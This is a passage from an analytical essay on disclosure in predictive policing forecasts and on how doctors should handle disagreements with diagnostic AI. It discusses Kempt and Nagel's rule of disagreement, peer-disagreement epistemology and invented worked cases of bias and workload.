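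Ratcliffe argued that forecasts should be compared with what police would do without them. Sergeants have always sent extra officers to places they thought were dangerous, with their own biases and no record of their reasons. That is a good reason to test forecasts against sergeants' judgment, but it doesn't justify presenting a forecast that repeats their old choices as a discovery about crime.

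### What a forecast should disclose

An officer who receives a forecast needs to know how police learned of the crimes it is based on. For burglary, the screen could show, with figures invented here, "Residents reported 38 of the 40 burglaries used in this forecast. Officers found the other two on patrol." An officer who thinks another street is worse would then have to explain why burglary victims there are not calling the police. There may be a good reason, such as fear of the police, but the officer would know what to look for.

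A drug forecast might need a different message: "Officers on patrol found 45 of the 50 drug offenses used in this forecast. They spent nine times as many hours here as in the next neighborhood. These figures can't show which neighborhood has more drug crime." A department that has to write this message should probably not use the forecast to direct patrols until it has corrected the data.

The screen should also give the date of the latest records. If the data stop on Sunday and a shooting happened on Monday, officers who expect retaliation know something that isn't in the data. And the screen should state how often the predicted crime occurs, because "high risk" may mean violence on one shift in 20. Officers who knew that would be less likely to dismiss the forecast after three quiet nights or to treat everyone they met as a suspect.

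Nobody seems to have tested such messages with patrol officers. A department could test both the forecasts and the officers' knowledge by having officers name the places they would patrol before they see the program's choices. Where the two disagree, the department could choose at random which place gets the patrol, then compare the crimes that residents later report in both places. It would need many months of results because crimes are rare in any one block.

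## Proposals for a rule when doctor and AI disagree

A doctor has to decide about one patient, sometimes within minutes, and can't test a disagreement the way a police department can by sending patrols to one place this week and the other next week. *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) proposes a "rule of disagreement" for such cases. The doctor and an AI each make a diagnosis. If the two match, the doctor goes ahead. If they conflict, the doctor must ask another doctor for a second opinion.

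Many doctors would want a third opinion when a physician and an AI disagree. In the survey *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice*, 86 of 162 physicians (53%) wanted one when the two were equally accurate, while 72 favored the physician and one favored the AI. If the AI were more accurate than physicians, 108 of 160 (68%) would want a third opinion.

### The argument for a second doctor

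Kempt and Nagel's argument has five steps:

1. Doctors are experts of equal standing, so a colleague's diagnosis deserves as much weight as the doctor's own.
2. If the colleague agrees, the doctor has no new reason for doubt. If the colleague disagrees, the doctor in charge must justify the final diagnosis. This is the burden of justification.
3. Two doctors can meet that burden by exchanging reasons. One might point to a shadow on a scan, and the other might explain why it is harmless.
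4. An AI can't take part in such an exchange. Software can highlight what most affected the AI's output, but the doctor has to work out why it mattered, and the AI won't reconsider when the doctor objects.
5. Somebody must answer for the diagnosis, and a machine can't.

A doctor who disagrees with an AI cannot confirm its diagnosis or properly explain why it is wrong. A second doctor can discuss the evidence and share the responsibility.

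Step 4 fits image-reading systems better than language models, which offer reasons and respond to objections. But as the tests of GPT-4o showed, a language model may change its answer in response to a bad objection as readily as to a good one.

To support step 5, Kempt and Nagel imagine a colleague who sends a conflicting diagnosis and then dies before anyone can discuss it. They say the first doctor may not simply adopt that diagnosis, however good the colleague's record, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. This is a good argument against copying an answer blindly but a weaker one for calling in someone else, since the first doctor could re-examine the evidence, change their mind and take responsibility for the new diagnosis.

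### Peers who disagree

The first step relies on the idea of an epistemic peer, someone equally well placed to answer a particular question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) distinguishes peers who are equally likely to be right in general from peers who are equally likely to be right when they disagree. In its example of the second kind, two students, Janice and Danny, have often compared their math homework. When their answers differed, each was right 40% of the time, and both were wrong the other 20%. The next time they disagree, Danny has no more reason to trust his answer than hers, unless one of them had an advantage, such as more time.

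According to the Equal Weight View, peers who disagree should move toward each other's view. If one is 70% sure of something and the other is 30% sure, both should end up at 50%. Neither may dismiss the other just for disagreeing. A doctor could discount an AI's diagnosis because the AI had no access to the ECG, but not by reasoning that the patient has acid reflux and so the AI must be wrong, since whether the patient has reflux is what they disagree about.

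The Steadfast View holds that a person may reasonably stand firm in a disagreement. One argument for it is that people have evidence they can't pass on, such as an experienced doctor's sense that a patient looks ill. Critics reply that the other person has such evidence too. Suppose two people with equally good eyesight look out of a window, and one sees the dean in the courtyard while the other sees nobody. Neither can share what they saw, but both should become less sure. By the same reasoning, a doctor's private evidence justifies standing firm only if it outweighs the evidence that only the AI has.

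### Whether an AI can be a peer

*¿Es la inteligencia artificial doxástica un igual epistémico?* (Murcia Carbonell, 2024) argues that an AI can't be an epistemic peer. On this account, peers must have the same evidence, be equally good at judging it, and be able to share all their reasons. An AI can meet the first two conditions but not the third, because it can't identify the reasons behind its answer.

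Murcia Carbonell's own example suggests that the first condition often fails as well. In it, a taxi driver compares his route to the airport with one from Google Maps. He may know that his car overheats in the city center, while Maps has live traffic data that he lacks. Similarly, doctors and AIs often have different evidence.

However, something can provide good evidence without giving reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two equally reliable thermometers, one reading 72 and the other 75. It would be silly to trust the 72 just because you're holding that thermometer. *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (Majszak and Sartori, 2026) likewise argues that an AI can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Kempt and Nagel are right that a doctor can't argue with a thermometer, but ignoring one would still be a mistake.

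A hospital could therefore count results, as the two students did, without deciding whether its AI is really a peer. Suppose it follows up 200 past disagreements about lung clots and finds that the AI was right in 90, the doctor in 80 and neither in 30. The two would then deserve roughly equal weight in such cases, unless the doctor knows something unusual about the patient. The follow-up would have to include patients whom nobody tested, or selective labels would bias the count.

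### Agreement can be wrong too

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object to step 2. They argue that a doctor needs to justify agreement as well, because two experts can reach the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence. Two doctors can check for this by comparing their reasons, but a doctor can't do this with an AI. So if a doctor who disagrees with an AI needs to consult another doctor, a doctor who agrees with it does too, and the AI saves no time.

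In an invented case, doctors at a hospital diagnose acid reflux in 1,000 patients, 20 of whom are really having heart attacks. The hospital tries two AIs as a check, one trained on what later happened to past patients and the other on the diagnoses doctors gave those patients. Each AI wrongly flags 50 of the 980 patients who do have reflux.

| AI learned from | Heart attacks flagged | Heart attacks among patients the AI agreed had reflux |
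|---|---|---|
| What happened later | 12 of 20 | 8 of 938 (0.9%) |
| Doctors' diagnoses | 2 of 20 | 18 of 948 (1.9%) |

Before using either AI, the hospital knew that 2% of these patients were having heart attacks. That risk is less than half as high when the first AI agrees with the doctors, but barely changes when the second agrees, because the second has learned to miss the same patients they do. Under the rule of disagreement, the hospital would still treat all 948 diagnoses as confirmed and send home 18 people who are having heart attacks.

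Jongsma and Sand are therefore right that agreement can't justify itself, but that doesn't mean every agreement needs a second doctor. With the first AI, agreement is good evidence, and a second doctor would have to see 938 patients to find at most eight heart attacks. The hospital could instead have second doctors review a random sample of agreements. This wouldn't catch most of the missed heart attacks, but over time it would show which kind of AI the hospital has.

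### Disagreements a doctor can make sense of

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) take a more flexible approach in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, using three patients who may have breast cancer to separate real disagreements from errors. With the first patient, the conflict comes from the doctor's mistake in copying down the treatment history. With the second, the AI malfunctions, misreading the images and reporting late-stage cancer in a woman who feels well. With the third, the doctor sees no cancer and the AI reports an early stage, but the doctor can see how the AI might have reached that result. Kempt and colleagues call this a meaningful disagreement.

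In a meaningful disagreement, they say, the doctor may make the final decision and has a "prerogative to be wrong," but still needs a reason for rejecting the AI's diagnosis. Being willing to take the blame is not enough, because the doctor owes the patient proper consideration of the evidence. The doctor therefore has an ethical duty to justify the rejection, even if the AI has no greater authority than the doctor.

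This approach could avoid many second opinions, but it depends on doctors judging their own reasons well. The bail judges whose overrides did no good presumably had reasons too. The three categories are also easier to apply afterward than during the decision, when a doctor looking at an unexpected result may not know whether the AI has malfunctioned or detected something real.

In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) reaches a similar position on English law. Doctors have no general duty to follow an AI, however accurate it is on average. But if an official health body has endorsed the tool and the doctor can interpret its output, a doctor who departs from it should be able to explain why, for example by pointing to a fact about the patient or a known limit of the tool. Blindly following an output that conflicts with the patient's symptoms could also be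 negligent.

Requiring a justification only for disagreement gives a busy doctor a reason to agree. Some of Allegheny's screeners were reluctant to do the extra work of departing from a score, and finding a second doctor is even more work. Kempt and Nagel worry in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* that doctors will look at the AI's diagnosis first and fit their own to it. They suggest that software hold back the AI's diagnosis until the doctor has made one. Software that does this should also keep the doctor's original diagnosis and count a later switch as a disagreement. Otherwise doctors could avoid the second opinion by changing their answer.

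### A second doctor with the same bias

In another invented case, a 34-year-old woman arrives short of breath. Her record mentions panic attacks, and the doctor diagnoses another one. The AI flags a possible blood clot in her lungs. As the rule requires, the doctor asks a colleague, who trained in the same department and also tends to blame anxiety when a young woman can't catch her breath. The colleague agrees, and both doctors sign the diagnosis of a panic attack, although the woman has a clot.

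Suppose the AI is right in 30 of every 100 disagreements like this one. The second opinion is less useful if the colleague shares the first doctor's bias.

| Second doctor | Backs the first doctor when there is a clot | Backs the first doctor when there is no clot | Chance of a clot after both doctors agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not share the bias | 6 of 30 | 63 of 70 | 6 ÷ 69 = 9% |
| Shares the bias | 24 of 30 | 63 of 70 | 24 ÷ 87 = 28% |

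Two matching opinions reduce the estimated chance of a clot from 30% to 9% if the colleague is unbiased, but only to 28% if the colleague is biased. In the biased case, the doctors will probably feel much more certain than they should. The same problem of shared evidence led radiologists to count one shadow twice.

Choosing a colleague from another department might help, but many doctors elsewhere may have the same bias. A test would often be more useful than another opinion. For a suspected lung clot, doctors can measure D-dimer, a substance that clots release into the blood as they break down. In a patient at fairly low risk, a normal result makes a clot unlikely, regardless of either doctor's views about anxiety.

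### Disagreements worth keeping

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, object to any standard rule for doctors, whether to defer to the AI, overrule it or ask a colleague. They argue that such rules assume either the doctor or the AI is right, when both may be wrong or each partly right.

Their example is a 75-year-old with a small lung clot and a history of bleeding in the gut. An imaginary AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor, Dr. Parker, prefers to watch the patient closely without drugs. The patient is stable and worried about bleeding, which the AI may not take into account. Medical guidelines don't settle the question.

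A second doctor might not settle the disagreement either. Finding one takes time when a clot may need prompt treatment, and the second doctor might recommend yet another treatment. Pozzi and colleagues would rather Dr. Parker took the disagreement as a reason to think again. She might repeat a test, look for more evidence or choose a short course of blood thinners.

The last suggestion needs care, because moving toward a peer's view means changing one's confidence in each answer, and a compromise between the answers may be worse than both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two friends splitting a restaurant bill, where one calculates that each share is $43 and the other calculates $45. They should take both figures seriously, but they have no reason to believe the answer is $44. Similarly, a short course of blood thinners may be right for this patient, but the evidence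 for it has to come from patients who had short courses.

Pozzi and colleagues are more persuasive about why people and AIs disagree. Dr. Parker and the AI may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or agree on all the facts but disagree about whether a clot or a bleed is the worse risk. A second doctor can help with missing or misread evidence. Only the patient can say which risk they would rather take, so Dr. Parker should explain both options to them.

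This suggests limiting the rule to diagnosis, for which Kempt and Nagel wrote it. The idea that hospitals should have no standard procedure at all is harder to accept, because a tired doctor could then ignore a disagreement instead of thinking about it.

### The cost in time

Kempt and Nagel accept that their rule gives up some of the AI's speed. They would drop the rule where no doctor is available, since an AI's diagnosis may then be better than none.

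*AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* gives a rough idea of the workload. Radiologists using a chest X-ray system in ordinary practice disagreed with it 6.5% of the time on average. If that rate applied to whole cases and a second opinion took ten minutes, 1,000 cases would require:

| When a second doctor reviews the case | Reviews | Doctor's time |
|---|---|---|
| Only when doctor and AI disagree | 65 | 11 hours |
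| Also in a random 5% of agreements | 112 | 19 hours |
| Always | 1,000 | 167 hours |

Whether the 11 hours would increase or reduce the total workload depends on what the hospital does now. German breast cancer screening already requires a second expert to check the first doctor's diagnosis, so the rule could replace most of those checks. In an emergency room where one doctor normally decides alone, all 65 reviews would be extra work, and some would be needed in the middle of the night.

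The delay can also harm the patient, who goes untreated while waiting for the second opinion. The rule therefore needs a default for the meantime, such as keeping the patient under observation. If waiting is more dangerous than treatment, the doctor should treat first and get the second opinion afterward.

### What to show the second doctor

The second doctor should read the patient's record and test results and write down an opinion before seeing today's diagnosis from either the first doctor or the AI. Trials of AI advice found no clear overall advantage to showing it either before or after doctors form their own judgment. But the second doctor is there to give an independent opinion, and can't do that after reading "panic attack" as the diagnosis.

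The system can then show both diagnoses and where they differ. Berz recommends that AI tools display the facts about the patient that most affected the estimate, how uncertain the estimate is, and whether the patient is unlike those in the training data. The second doctor also needs to know what information the AI lacked and how similar disagreements turned out. For the woman with the clot, the screen could say: "The AI flagged a lung clot mainly because of her fast pulse and recent surgery. It did not use today's examination. In 100 earlier disagreements like this one, the AI was right in 30."

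Hiding the diagnoses won't work if second doctors see only disputed cases, because they will know from the request that the AI disagreed with the first doctor. Including the random sample of agreements would fix this. In the example above, 47 of the 112 cases would be agreements, so a second doctor couldn't tell from the request whether the AI and the first doctor had disagreed.
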